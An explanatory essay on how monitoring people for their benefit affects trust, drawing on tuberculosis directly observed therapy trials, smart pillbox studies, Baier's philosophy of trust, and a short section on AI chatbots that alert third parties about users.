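# How AI-mediated monitoring of people changes the relationships it is meant to support

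## What it means to monitor people for their own benefit

Supportive monitoring means watching a person with the stated aim of helping them. Examples include clinics tracking whether patients take their medicine, schools using software to scan pupils' writing for signs of self-harm, and some AI companies having their chatbots alert a relative when a user seems suicidal. Police forces and advertisers also watch people, often with similar tools, but they do so to catch someone or sell something.

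The longest record of the effects of supportive monitoring comes from tuberculosis care. Treatment usually takes about six months, and patients who take their pills irregularly can relapse or develop drug-resistant disease, and can infect others. A clinic that monitors them is therefore protecting other people as well as the patient. Such mixed motives are common in supportive monitoring. For example, a school that worries about one pupil also worries about the others, and about who will get the blame.

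### From a signal to a response

A 37-year-old woman in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, kept her tuberculosis pills in a smart pillbox that sent a record to a central database each time she opened it. If the record showed two or three missed doses in a week, a nurse or counsellor phoned her. She was one of 62 patients interviewed about the boxes for *Acceptability of using the medication monitor and experience of a differentiated care* (Mukora, Ahumah and colleagues, 2023). She liked the text messages and "being called and asked why you didn't open the box", because if she had forgotten her pills, she would then go and take them.

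Her case has four steps. A device records a signal (the box stayed shut). Someone or something interprets the signal (she missed a dose). That interpretation goes to a third person (the nurse), who then acts on it (by phoning). School software and chatbot alerts follow the same steps, with a pupil's essay or a user's message as the signal.

*Evaluation of implementation and effectiveness of digital adherence technology with differentiated care* (Tadesse, Mohammed and colleagues, 2021), the plan for an Ethiopian trial, shows how much can depend on whether a patient opens a medication box. If the patient has not opened it, a reminder text goes out at three in the afternoon. The next day the patient's name appears on a health worker's task list, and the health worker phones unless she knows of a network fault. After five missed doses in a row, a community health worker visits the patient's home.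 After more than 14 missed doses, staff consider taking the box away and returning the patient to directly observed therapy (DOT), in which someone watches the patient swallow each dose.

Monitoring can fail at every step. *Acceptability of Digital Adherence Technologies to support people with drug-susceptible TB* (Dube, Mboniswa and colleagues, 2025) reports that some South African patients got texts about missed doses after they had taken their pills from the box, so the signal itself was wrong. *Implementation of Medication Event Reminder Monitors among patients* (Drabarek, Anh and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews with 20 patients in rural Vietnam, where the signal was right but the judgement based on it was unreliable. All ten patients who left home for work took their pills out early and carried them in a pocket or bag, with no intent to deceive anyone. One man opened his box at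 about half past six and swallowed the pills at about half past nine, because that was when his doctor had told him to take them. The record showed only that the box had been opened, so nobody could tell from it when, or whether, he had swallowed the pills.

The last step, contacting the patient, depends on people. In Tadesse, Mganga and colleagues' *Feasibility and acceptability of the smart pillbox and medication label* (2024), a survey in four countries, 25 of 210 pillbox users said they had missed a dose. Nine of the 25 said no health worker had contacted them about it, and seven of those nine lived in the Philippines. The numbers are small and rely on patients' memories, but for those nine, the monitoring recorded a missed dose without leading to help.

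### Trust and assurance

Trusting someone means relying on them when they could let you down, while assurance means relying on them because you can check. A mother who lets her son walk home alone trusts him. If she follows his phone on a map the whole way, she has assurance, and the map would work just as well if she did not trust him at all.

Much of the philosophical debate goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier described trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Trust differs from other ways of depending on people because it counts on their good will. A shopper who hears that someone has poisoned food in shops may still buy food there because she expects the new security guards to scare poisoners off. In Baier's terms, she no longer trusts other people but relies on their fear of the guards.

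When we trust someone with something we care about, we also give them some discretion over how to look after it, and they can fail us by taking on too much. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. Her example of a friend who hears about our troubles is closer to monitoring. We trust the friend to listen and keep the matter private, but usually not to act on it without asking us first.

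A pillbox that keeps a record lets the nurse depend less on the patient's word. But the patient has to trust the nurse more than before, because she must read the record fairly, keep it private and use it to help.

Some philosophers see a conflict between checking on someone, as the nurse might, and trusting them. They point to cases like one in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in which A trusts B to drive straight home after work but then secretly follows B all the way. A seems to have stopped trusting B, because trust seems to require accepting that you could be let down, and A has tried to rule that out. The same entry allows that trust is compatible with trivial checks and with precautions such as buying extra insurance when a teenager borrows the car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that monitoring reduces trust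 only after "a certain threshold perhaps", but nobody has said where that threshold lies.

Writers on this side often quote Baier's line that trust "is a fragile plant", which may not survive an inspection of its roots. By inspection she meant asking what each side's trust rests on, which is different from watching what the other person does. Elsewhere in the article, she argued that a husband who suspects his wife has mixed motives can sensibly go on trusting her while he grows more vigilant. His trust gives way to "mere reliance on his threat advantage" only once he concludes that nothing but fear keeps her to her duties. According to the chapter *Baier's Hume*, her later work counts both constant checking and never checking for fear of giving insult among the pathologies of trust.

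Checking can arguably also produce trust. After an affair, the unfaithful partner's word is weak evidence, so some couples agree that he will show his phone and account for his evenings for a while. If things go well, the checks become less frequent and trust returns. The example is persuasive because both partners know about the checks and expect them to end, and neither is true of the secret drive home. The pillbox is more like the couple's arrangement than the secret drive, since patients in these trials agree to use it and return it when treatment ends. But most of them have betrayed nobody, and some may take the box as a sign of suspicion they did nothing to earn.

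Baier's moral test is more useful here than the argument about definitions. She proposed that a trust relationship is decent if it could survive each side knowing what the other relies on. Two men interviewed by Mukora and colleagues show how the test applies. One, aged 36, said it felt good to know that people besides his family were looking out for his health. Another, aged 37, also found the box helpful, but said he was scared that it might alert the clinic (the researchers gloss his word "afraid" as "mindful"). A clinic could openly tell the first man that it relies on his feeling of being cared for. It would be harder to tell the second that it relies on his fear, and doing so would give him a reason to look for a way around the box.

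### Resistance, gaming and coercion

Resistance is refusing, avoiding or quitting the monitoring, as when a teenager leaves her phone at a friend's house so that her parents cannot track her. Patients resist for reasons that can have little to do with the device. Dube and colleagues found that follow-up after missed doses improved relations between patients and clinic staff, yet some patients disliked the home visits. A woman of 26 explained that neighbours who see the clinic's van at a gate know that the person inside has not been taking her medicine. In that case the box has worked as intended, but the clinic's response has exposed the patient. If she then drops out, the clinic can no longer monitor someone who may need help more than those who stay.

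Gaming a system means satisfying its proxy, the thing it measures, without doing what the proxy stands for. An office worker games an activity tracker by jiggling his mouse during a nap. A 67-year-old man in the KwaZulu-Natal interviews left his pillbox at home when he stayed with relatives, and had someone at home open and close it when the alarm rang. "It has recorded that I have taken my medication", he said. He may well have taken his pills while he was away, but the clinic could not know, and a perfect record would have led the clinic to help someone else instead.

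Observers can also falsify records. At a clinic in South Africa's Western Cape, patients chose a relative or friend to watch them take each dose and sign a card. In *Directly Observed Therapy to Measure Adherence to Tuberculosis Medication in Observational Research*, Ragan, Gill and colleagues (2021) judged this arrangement highly vulnerable to falsification. For their own study, they hired community workers to observe the patients, and had to monitor the workers as well. Each worker scanned a code on the patient's medicine box, a phone logged the location, and supervisors looked for suspicious runs of perfect results.

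Coercion is getting people to comply by threatening them or leaving them no acceptable way to refuse. A father who will pay his adult daughter's rent only while she keeps a tracking app on her phone is coercing her if she has nowhere else to live. The line is less clear in health care. *Improving Treatment Adherence with Integrated Patient Management for TB Patients in Morocco* describes community health workers who phoned patients who had not collected their medicine for at least two weeks, visited those who did not answer or follow instructions, and continued until the patients complied. Persistent visits are not threats, and they may be what a sick person needs, but a patient who wanted to be left alone had no obvious way to end them except to comply.

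Coercion can increase the number of doses recorded while making it harder to help the patient. Suppose a man skips his pills because they make him vomit. A nurse who knew this could treat the nausea or talk to a doctor about the drugs. But if he is afraid of her call, he has reason to open the pillbox on time and throw the pills away. Harsher consequences for an alert give people more reason to game the monitoring, which makes its data less useful to anyone who wants to help them.

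### How often an alert is right

Three measures describe how accurate a monitoring system is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the problem whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the problem whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

People often mistake high sensitivity and specificity for high positive predictive value, which also depends on how common the problem is. If very few people in a group have the problem, even a small error rate among everyone else can produce more false alarms than true ones. Designers can usually catch more real cases by making a system quicker to raise an alert, but this also produces more false alarms.

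False alarms also affect relationships. A 25-year-old woman told Mukora and colleagues' interviewers that the reminder texts irritated her because she had already opened the box, taken her pills at nine and closed it. A false alarm would do much more harm if it went to her mother or the police and concerned what she might be about to do.

### What AI changes

AI makes continuous watching cheap. A nurse has time for only so many calls a day, but software can scan every message thousands of pupils write, at any hour, for little more than the price of the computing.

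AI also extends monitoring from what people do to their states of mind. An electronic pillbox records whether its lid moved, while a language model can estimate from someone's words whether they are depressed or intend to hurt themselves or someone else. Such estimates may be far more useful than a record of lid movements, but they are harder to check, because intentions change and people joke, quote others and exaggerate.

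An AI system can send a guess about a person's mental state to a third party without a human deciding to send it, and before anyone who knows the person has looked at it. Pillbox systems already send automatic messages, but these are reminders to the patient about a missed dose.

The largest change is that the observer may also be the confidant. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer conversation and emotional support. One user found it easier to talk to her Replika than to friends because a bot would not judge her. Users were realistic about the companies behind the bots, and another withheld his deepest secrets. But they could not deal with the companion and the company separately, because the company runs the companion and collects what users tell it. The sample is too small to show how common these attitudes are,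 but the interviews do show why Baier's friend is a poor model for a chatbot that sends alerts. The user confides as if to that friend, while a company has decided in advance when to pass the matter on. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Karen Jones holds that we can trust only things with wills, including firms, and can merely rely on machinery. On that view the user's trust, if it is trust, has to be trust in the company.

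Many pill-monitoring devices contain little or no AI. The Ethiopian system counts missed days and follows fixed rules, and for most of DOT's history one person has watched another swallow the pills. Studies of these methods provide evidence about being monitored and about what clinics do with the results, but not about how well a language model recognises despair or what happens to people who find out that the system they confided in has reported them.

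## Watching tuberculosis patients swallow their pills

Tuberculosis drugs kill most of a patient's bacteria in the first few weeks, and many patients then feel well and want to go back to work. Killing the rest takes months more. A woman who stops early may relapse, and if she takes her drugs on and off, the surviving bacteria can become resistant to them. She may then give her children a form of the disease that is much harder to treat, whereas someone who skips blood pressure tablets mostly harms himself.

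Doctors began to deal with this by watching patients take their pills. *Directly observed therapy for treating tuberculosis* (Karumbi and Garner, 2015) reports that studies in Madras and Hong Kong had adopted the practice by the 1960s. Under directly observed therapy (DOT), the patient and an observer meet for every dose. The observer, who may be a nurse, a volunteer or a relative, watches the patient swallow the pills and records it for the clinic. Some programmes do this for the whole course of treatment and others only for the first two months.

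DOT can take up a large part of a patient's week. In a trial near Cape Town in the mid-1990s, new patients on DOT had to come to the clinic five days a week for eight weeks and three days a week for another 18, a total of 94 visits, all during working hours.

### A package named after one of its parts

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared tuberculosis a global emergency in April 1993 and responded with a package called DOTS, for "directly observed treatment, short-course". aidsmap's *Family support just as good as directly observed therapy for TB treatment* lists its five parts: government funding for tuberculosis control, sputum microscopy to find infectious patients, a regular supply of drugs, standard records of how patients fared, and a standard course of at least four drugs given under directly observed treatment (DOT).

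The name has caused confusion ever since. Vo, Ashesh and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity over DOT*, note that many policymakers take DOTS to mean the whole package, while most patients take it to mean the health worker who must be there when they swallow their pills. Observation is also the expensive part. It accounts for up to 75% of what providers spend on treating tuberculosis, according to McLaren, Milliken and colleagues (2016), in *Does directly observed therapy improve tuberculosis treatment?*

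WHO promoted observation before anyone had good evidence for it. Paul Garner and Jimmy Volmink reviewed the subject for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. As aidsmap reported, they pointed out that even in 1997 WHO had no trial of direct observation. The Cape Town results came out the following year. The evidence came from places that had introduced the package and seen their results improve. But if a district gets reliable drugs, a working laboratory and observers in the same year, and more patients recover, nobody can tell how much the observers contributed.

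### The randomised trials

A randomised trial can isolate the effect of observation because all patients get the same drugs from the same health service, but only some, chosen at random, have an observer. The others take their pills at home by themselves, which researchers call self-administered treatment.

The trial near Cape Town, Zwarenstein and colleagues' *Randomized controlled trial of self-supervised and directly observed treatment of tuberculosis* (1998), included 216 adults from two poor communities, 111 of them on DOT. The other 105 collected their drugs once a week, or sent a relative, and filled in their own record cards. Treatment succeeded for 54% of the observed patients and 60% of those treating themselves, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These percentages include patients who finished the course without a final test. Counting only cures, Karumbi and Garner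 report 42 of the 111 observed patients (38%) and 31 of 61 self-treating patients (51%). They set aside some of the self-treating group for another comparison.

The surprising result in Cape Town came from patients who had had tuberculosis before, the people a clinic would be most inclined to watch. Treatment succeeded for 74% of those who took their pills on their own and only 42% of those who were observed. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, but it comes from a subgroup of an already small trial. Zwarenstein and colleagues suggested that supportive relations between patients and staff might do more good than "authoritarian surveillance". That may be right, though the trial compared treatment results, not kinds of relationship.

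In one of the two communities, another group took their pills at the home of a lay health worker, who went looking for anyone who missed a single day. In this group, 57% (31 of 54) were cured, compared with 41% (9 of 22) of the self-treating patients Karumbi and Garner used as the comparison group. The groups were so small that the true effect could be anything from a fifth fewer cures to more than twice as many.

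*Effectiveness of the direct observation component of DOTS for tuberculosis* (Walley, Khan and colleagues, 2001) compared three ways of supervising treatment among 497 adults in Pakistan, at three sites whose tuberculosis services met WHO's guidelines. The cure rate was 64% among the 170 patients observed by health workers, 55% among the 165 observed by family members, and 62% among the 162 who treated themselves. Patients in the health-worker group had to meet their observer six times a week for the first two months, at a clinic if they lived close enough and otherwise with a community health worker at or near home. The self-treating patients collected their drugs once every two weeks. Observation at a health facility cost $310, compared with $164 for self-treatment.

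Khan, Walley and colleagues (2005), in *Tuberculosis patient adherence to direct observation*, interviewed 32 of the trial's Pakistani patients in depth and found that 13 had not kept to their assigned form of observation. Most of the 13 had to go to a health facility, which they said was inconvenient. Facility workers expressed cynical and uncaring views. Community health workers were more positive, but they set the observation times to suit themselves.

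The largest trial, in Thailand, is also the best evidence in favour of DOT. Its 836 patients included 414 on DOT, who could choose their own observer, and about 85% of them chose a relative. The cure rate was 76% with DOT and 67% without it. But the two groups differed in more than observation. Health workers visited the homes of patients with a relative or neighbour as observer, twice a month at first and then monthly, and checked their treatment cards, counted pills and tested urine. The self-treating patients got a month's supply of drugs at a time and no supervision between appointments. (The researchers did not tell patients that they were in a study.)

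A much smaller trial in Taiwan had the same difficulty. A case manager watched 32 patients take their pills for two months and then visited them weekly, while another 32 took theirs on their own and had one unannounced visit a month. In the observed group 94% were cured, compared with 69% in the other. In an Australian trial of 173 patients, mostly foreign nationals, a relative watched one group take their pills, and a nurse phoned weekly and visited every two weeks. Completion rates were similar, at about 75% for the observed patients and 78% for the others. The researchers assigned patients alternately instead of at random, which makes it easier for staff to influence who goes into which group.

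Researchers in Baltimore tested DOT on 300 people who injected drugs and had tuberculosis infection without active disease. An outreach nurse met one group twice a week to watch them take preventive medicine. The rest took it by themselves, some with monthly meetings led by a former drug user and some with only a monthly clinic visit. The completion rate was 79% both with and without observation, though a $10 monthly stipend may have helped the self-treating patients keep taking the medicine.

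In four further trials, every patient had an observer, and the trials compared different observers or meeting places. Two in Tanzania, with 522 and 587 patients, compared observation in the community with daily trips to a health facility. Trials of 907 patients in Nepal and 1,353 in Swaziland compared relatives with community health workers. In Nepal the cure rate was slightly higher with relatives (89% against 85%), and in Swaziland it was higher with health workers (68% against 61%). When Karumbi and Garner pooled these comparisons, neither the kind of observer nor the place made a clear difference. If strict scrutiny kept patients on their pills, health workers should do better than relatives, who may ignore a missed dose. However, the Swazi patients observed by a relative also saw a health worker every week.

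### What the trials add up to

Karumbi and Garner pooled five trials, with 1,645 patients, that compared DOT with self-treatment. The risk ratio, which is the cure rate with DOT divided by the cure rate without it, was 1.08. A ratio above 1 favours DOT. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, was 0.91 to 1.27. If 617 of every 1,000 patients would be cured by treating themselves, the best estimate with DOT is 666, but the figure could be as low as 561 or as high as 784, which would still leave more than a fifth of patients uncured. DOT may therefore have a useful benefit or do some harm.

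Karumbi and Garner then sorted the trials by how often the self-treating patients were in contact with the health service.

| Contact with self-treating patients | Risk ratio for cure | Risk ratio for completion |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1.15 (1.06 to 1.25) | 1.12 (0.95 to 1.31) |
| Every two weeks | 0.96 (0.83 to 1.12) | 0.99 (0.87 to 1.14) |
| Weekly | 0.90 (0.68 to 1.21) | 1.04 (0.74 to 1.46) |

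DOT clearly raised cure rates only where the alternative was to see someone once a month. One explanation is that patients benefit from regular contact with somebody who asks how they are getting on, and that watching them swallow the pill adds little. If so, it would matter a great deal for other kinds of monitoring, but the evidence is thin. Each row for cure rests on one or two trials, and the pattern is much weaker for treatment completion. The two trials behind the top figure for cure, from Thailand and Taiwan, also had weaknesses in their methods that might have favoured DOT.

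*A Meta-Analysis of Self-Administered vs Directly Observed Therapy Effect on Microbiologic Failure* (Pasipanodya and Gumbo, 2013) looked instead at whether the bacteria were gone. It combined five trials with five observational studies, in which researchers followed patients without deciding who got an observer. One of the trials, with 1,203 patients in India, is not in the Cochrane review. Treatment failure usually meant that a patient's sputum still contained bacteria in the fifth month or later. Failure was about as common with DOT (1.5%) as without it (1.7%).

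Yet they also found that observed patients were less likely to default, which meant missing at least two months of doses in total. The pooled rates were 8.8% with DOT and 19.4% without. One very large Thai study strongly influences those figures, and in the trials alone the rates were much closer, at 16.3% and 18.2%. It still seems odd that DOT could keep more people in treatment without reducing failures. Pasipanodya and Gumbo point to their own laboratory experiments, in which treatment failed only when more than 60% of doses were missing, so perhaps many defaulters had already taken enough. Failures may also have been undercounted, because a patient who has disappeared by the third month gives no sputum sample in the fifth, and nobody records that he is still ill.

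Their data on relapse and drug resistance, the outcomes that matter most for other people, are too sparse to support a conclusion. Only one trial reported relapse, and their table and text are inconsistent about which group relapsed more.

DOT has its best results in the largest of the reviews, Alipanah, Jarlsberg and colleagues' *Adherence interventions and outcomes of tuberculosis treatment* (2018), which grew out of WHO's work on new guidelines. In five trials, treatment success was 6% lower among patients who took their pills unsupervised than among those on DOT (risk ratio 0.94, interval 0.89 to 0.98). There was no clear difference in cure alone.

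The Cochrane review and this one disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Karumbi and Garner estimated that DOT raised completion by 7%, with a confidence interval that included zero. Expressed the same way, Alipanah and colleagues' estimate is a rise of about 6%, with an interval that just excludes zero. At the completion rates typical of these trials, either figure means four or five more successes for every hundred patients. If the gain is real, it is worth having, though a health service would want to compare it with what else the observers' wages could buy.

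### Why observational studies look kinder to DOT

Alipanah and colleagues analyzed trials and observational studies separately, and the results differed widely. In the trials, the cure rate was 2% lower among self-treating patients than among those on DOT, a negligible difference. In 18 observational studies, it was 36% lower.

Part of the reason is that patients who get an observer may differ from those who do not. In a Bangkok study that Pasipanodya and Gumbo include, clinics gave self-treatment to patients who could not manage observation at a health centre or by their family. Someone who works nights and lives alone may end up in that group, and he might well drop out even if someone watched him. The large Thai study, Anuwatnonthakate, Limsomboon and colleagues' *Directly Observed Therapy and Improved Tuberculosis Treatment Outcomes in Thailand* (2008), followed 8,031 patients, 18% of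 whom had no observer. The default rate was 23.6% among self-treating patients and 7.7% among those with an observer. The researchers used a statistical method to compare similar patients, but it could adjust only for characteristics that had been recorded.

Selection can also make DOT look less effective than it is. Clinics in San Francisco and in Blackburn, England, required observation for patients they thought might not take their drugs, so the hardest cases were concentrated in the observed group.

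DOTS combines direct observation with other changes to tuberculosis care, so studies that compare results before and after a country adopts it cannot isolate the effect of observation. *Direct observation of treatment for tuberculosis*, by Wright, Walley and colleagues, describes the Swaziland trial, where the rate of cure or completion rose from 27% to 67% after community-based DOTS began. But every patient in the trial had an observer, so we cannot tell from it how the same programme would have done without observers.

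Observation may not explain the American successes either. In *Seeing pill-swallowing no TB cure*, Ishani Ganguli quotes Garner as saying that DOT programmes in the United States have "loads and loads of other things they do for the patient". He said WHO's strategy had added to the confusion by recommending DOT alongside other measures, such as meal tickets for homeless people. Pasipanodya and Gumbo also suspect that new money, better expertise and reliable drugs explain much of what older studies credited to observation.

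Defenders of DOT reply that the trials are misleading. Pope and Chaisson, in *TB treatment*, doubt that the South African, Thai and Pakistani trials measured DOT validly, because each delivered something different from its own definition of DOT. Khan and colleagues' interviews give them some support, since a patient who never turns up for observation still counts in the DOT group. Researchers count patients this way on purpose, to keep the most cooperative ones from collecting in one group. But the trials therefore tested a policy of telling patients to accept an observer, and they provide less evidence about what happens to patients who do accept one.

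Karumbi and Garner find this defence unreasonable. They argue that the researchers did what they could to make observation happen, and that it may be even harder outside a trial. This is a good answer for a health ministry deciding what to require, because if patients will not travel six times a week to be observed, that is one of the results of requiring observation.

### What patients say

Phumeza Tisile survived extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, a form that few drugs can treat, and now campaigns for patients. In her statement for Vo and colleagues, she says that directly observed therapy (DOT) "starts with the assumption that the person won't take their medication". Nobody explained to her why she needed an observer, and she took it personally. The nurses first gave her a week's pills at a time, then a month's supply once they "trusted" her. She asks why tuberculosis patients need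 watching when people with other chronic diseases do not.

Her clinic relaxed its checks over time, as the couple recovering from an affair did. But she had not betrayed anyone, and nobody told her the reason for the checks. A nurse could have said that the clinic watches everyone because taking pills for six months is hard for anybody and resistant tuberculosis is dangerous to others. That would have been much easier to say to a patient's face than "We think you won't take your pills," and it might have passed Baier's test, since it does not depend on the patient's ignorance.

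Tisile also says that going to the clinic every day adds to the stigma of the disease. McLaren and colleagues similarly say that frequent visits from health workers can make it harder for patients to keep their illness private. Fear of stigma and of losing their privacy may stop people from finishing treatment or getting tested.

Attending for observation can also cost patients money. The Pakistani patients whom Khan and colleagues studied thought their tuberculosis care efficient and economical on the whole, but they struggled to attend because of travel costs, lack of time, illness and the need to earn a living. A labourer paid by the day may lose his wages each time he goes to the clinic, even if the drugs are free. In surveys from 20 countries that Vo and colleagues cite, an average of 47% of affected households lost more than a fifth of their annual income to tuberculosis. The risk was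 1.5 times as high where patients had treatment support such as DOT. The costs of daily travel make it plausible that DOT made these households poorer, but the surveys don't prove it, since sicker patients may get more supervision.

Other patients like having somebody take an interest. The 36-year-old man in KwaZulu-Natal who was glad that people besides his family were looking out for his health had only a pillbox and a nurse at the end of a phone. An observer who comes every day can also notice that he is losing weight or cannot keep his pills down. Staff value the contact too. Stillo (2025), in *Human Rights, Ethics, and DOT*, reports that some of them fear losing their connection to patients who struggle with their treatment if DOT ends. (They also fear losing their funding.)

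### Detention in New York

Some health authorities can force patients to accept treatment. After an outbreak of drug-resistant tuberculosis, New York City changed its health code in 1993 so that the health commissioner could order patients to accept directly observed therapy (DOT) and detain those who seemed unlikely to finish treatment, even if they were no longer infectious. The city used these powers on only a small minority of patients.

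Detaining an infectious person who will not stay at home or take drugs protects other people from a real danger. The case for detention is weaker once the patient is no longer infectious, because the city is then locking him up for what may happen if he stops taking his pills. Under conditions listed in Saylor Academy's *Limitations on Human Rights*, a restriction must be strictly necessary, based on scientific evidence, limited in time, open to review, and the least intrusive means available. A city would fail that last condition if it detained a homeless man before offering him a room and someone to bring him his drugs.

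A health department's legal power to detain patients also changes what its requests mean. Thomas Frieden, then New York's health commissioner, told Ganguli that the city offered DOT to everyone with tuberculosis and that about 80% took it. Many may have welcomed it, but some may have accepted an observer because they knew the department could detain them. We can't tell from the 80% figure how many accepted for that reason.

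### Should DOT end?

Campaigners have turned these complaints into a case against DOT itself. In *Dismantling the Dogma of DOT*, Citro, Furin and colleagues (2024) assess its method, its history and the evidence for it from a human rights standpoint. Vo and colleagues, who belong to WHO's civil society task force on tuberculosis, want DOT to end. They argue that it treats patients as potential defaulters, takes away their dignity and autonomy, and often burdens marginalised groups most. They call surveillance "the antithesis of trust". Patients who feel treated this way may stop trusting health services and avoid them, which would help the disease spread.

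The campaigners' moral argument does not depend on whether DOT works, because a patient can resent being treated as unreliable even if the treatment cures her. But an imposition is easier to justify if it prevents many deaths, and the trial results strengthen their case. A gain of four or five successes per hundred patients, which may not be real, is a weak reason to make everyone else travel to a clinic every day.

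The trials give less support to the claim that observation drives patients away. In Pakistan the default rate was about 32% both with health workers watching and without any observer. In Thailand it was 6.5% with DOT and 13% without. In Cape Town it was higher with DOT, 14.4% against 8.6%, but the numbers are small. On the whole, patients who had begun treatment did not leave because of their observers. The trials leave out people who never came for a test because they dreaded what would follow. Tisile's account also does not show that trust makes patients more likely to recover.

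Frieden has been the best-known defender of DOT. He told Ganguli that 22 million people had received it and that trials failed to match real-world results, including "drastic differences" in New York, Texas and Baltimore. Those results deserve some weight, because a trial with a few hundred patients can miss effects that appear across a city over ten years. But these places improved many things at once, so their results cannot show that the same programmes would have done worse if patients had taken their pills at home.

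Frieden's better argument for offering DOT to everyone is that, in his experience, clinicians cannot predict who will stop taking their pills. Dick Menzies, a tuberculosis specialist at McGill University, told Ganguli that he and his colleagues decide case by case, using risk factors such as injecting drugs or psychiatric illness. If Frieden is right, that approach will burden many reliable patients and miss unreliable ones. Patients selected this way will also learn that their doctors doubt them. Offering DOT to everyone would avoid singling out patients within the clinic, but Tisile's objection would remain, because people with tuberculosis would still be treated differently from everyone else who takes pills.

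Ganguli also reports that experts see DOT as a way for staff to build good relationships with patients. The trials do not refute this, since none compared kind observers with unkind ones. In Pakistan, where facility workers had cynical views of their patients, the trial often tested DOT without any warmth. Still, a nurse can be kind once a week to a patient who takes his pills at home, and the results by frequency of contact suggest this may work about as well. McLaren and colleagues similarly argue that staff can spot failing treatment early and keep in touch with patients, two other benefits that defenders claim for DOT, without watching them swallow their pills.

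They wanted to settle the matter with a large trial in which some ordinary clinics would use DOT and others self-treatment. Vo and colleagues would now compare DOT with better forms of support, such as help with money and food, because they consider self-treatment too low a standard. They are also wary of replacing observers with digital devices, which many activists regard as another form of surveillance.

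### From observation to "treatment support"

WHO has already changed its language. Its End TB Strategy, which replaced the earlier programmes in 2015, uses the phrase "supportive treatment supervision by treatment partners" and does not mention DOT, as McLaren and colleagues point out. In 2017, according to Vo and colleagues, WHO replaced the term DOT with "treatment support" and recommended health education, counselling, digital devices and more flexible observation. Tereza Kasaeva, who directs WHO's tuberculosis department, says in Vo and colleagues' article that support should fit each person's circumstances and respect their preferences.

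Many national programmes have not followed. Vo and colleagues write that DOT is still the ruling principle of tuberculosis care, eight years after the change. WHO's guidance still allows observation, so a clinic can adopt the new name, "treatment support", and keep its daily queue. Some staff may also want to keep the queue because they fear losing funding or contact with patients. Stillo argues that programmes can move beyond DOT for most people without dismantling it entirely, so a patient who wants someone to come every morning could still ask for that.

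## Smart pillboxes and phone-reported doses

A woman who takes her tuberculosis pills at home avoids trips to the clinic, but the clinic hears little from her until she comes back for more. If she has a month's supply and stops taking them in the second week, nobody may notice until the fifth. Smart pillboxes and medication labels give the clinic a daily sign that she is still on treatment, without anyone having to watch her take them. Researchers use the term "digital adherence technologies" for devices or phone services that record signs of dose-taking and show them to health workers.

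### From the lid to the nurse's screen

A smart pillbox is a container with an electronic insert and room for about a month's pills. An alarm sounds and a light comes on at an hour agreed with the patient. When she lifts the lid, the insert records the time and sends it over the mobile network to a central server. If there is no signal, the box stores the record and sends it later. *Real-time electronic drug monitoring* (Jimah, Haberer and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of such boxes in a trial of preventive drugs in 13 countries. Each box also sent a daily "heartbeat" signal, even if no one opened it, so that staff could tell an unopened box from one with a dead battery. The cheapest version cost $50. Mukora and colleagues report that South African patients called theirs a "lunch box" or a "piano" because it was big and it rang.

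A patient using medication labels needs only a phone. Her blister packs carry a printed code, which she texts to a free number each time she takes her pills. 99DOTS is the original system of this kind. Shewamene, Belachew and colleagues (2024) explain in *Facilitators and barriers to uptake of digital adherence technologies* that each code in Ethiopia stayed valid for a week. A patient who had sent it on Monday could therefore send it again on Tuesday without touching the pack.

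Health workers see each patient's record as a calendar with one coloured square per day. *Engagement With Digital Adherence Technologies as Measures of Intervention Fidelity Among Adults* (Alacapa, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025) explains the colours used in the ASCENT trials, which tested pillboxes and labels in five countries. A square is dark green if the patient opened the box or sent the text. If she did neither, it turns light red at midnight. The health worker can then ask her what happened and change the square by hand, to light green if she says she took her pills or to dark red if she says she did not.

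The response to a red square depends on the country. In the Philippines, according to *Digital Adherence Technologies and Differentiated Care for Tuberculosis Treatment* (Leung, Alacapa and colleagues, 2024), patients received a reminder text at 4 p.m. and another at 8 a.m. the next day if the day had passed without a signal. Health workers were instructed to phone after one missed dose and arrange a home visit after two in a row. In the South African trial whose patients Mukora and colleagues interviewed, patients received only a text after one missed dose in a week and no home visit until the fourth.

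Differentiated care means giving more help to the patients whose records show missed doses. A nurse with a hundred patients cannot phone them all every day, but she may be able to phone the six who appear to have missed doses. This can work only if those six are the patients who need her help and she does phone them.

### The trials

Researchers have tested these systems in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole clinics or districts to one method or another. Assigning individual patients would be awkward because the same nurse would have to follow up with some of them and not others.

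The Chinese trial is the most informative because everyone in it had a pillbox. Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Digital adherence technologies to improve tuberculosis treatment outcomes in China*, divided 24 counties and districts into two groups and analysed the results of 2,686 patients. In one group the boxes rang every morning, and at each monthly visit the doctor could go through the record with the patient. If the box had stayed shut on 20% to 50% of days, village and township doctors would start visiting the patient at home. If it had stayed shut on more than half, or on 20% to 50% for a second time, the patient would switch to DOT. In the other group the boxes were silent, the doctors could not see the records, and most patients took their pills unsupervised.

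In the records, patients with silent boxes missed 27% of their doses, and patients with ringing boxes missed 11%. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Liu and colleagues estimated that the ringing boxes reduced missed doses by 57%.

But the patients did no better. In each group, 16% had a poor outcome within 18 months, meaning they died, dropped out, did not respond to treatment, had to switch to drugs for resistant tuberculosis, or fell ill with tuberculosis again.

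A South African trial in 18 clinics found similar results. It also gave everyone a box and left the boxes silent in half the clinics (*The effect of smart pillboxes on TB stigma among adults*). Recorded adherence was higher with the ringing boxes, at about 89%, but treatment outcomes did not improve, according to a summary by Tadesse, Sahile and colleagues (2024) in *Cluster-randomized trial of digital adherence technologies and differentiated care*. Charalambous, Maraba and colleagues, who ran the trial, still think the gain in adherence justifies further use of the boxes (*Treatment adherence and clinical outcomes*).

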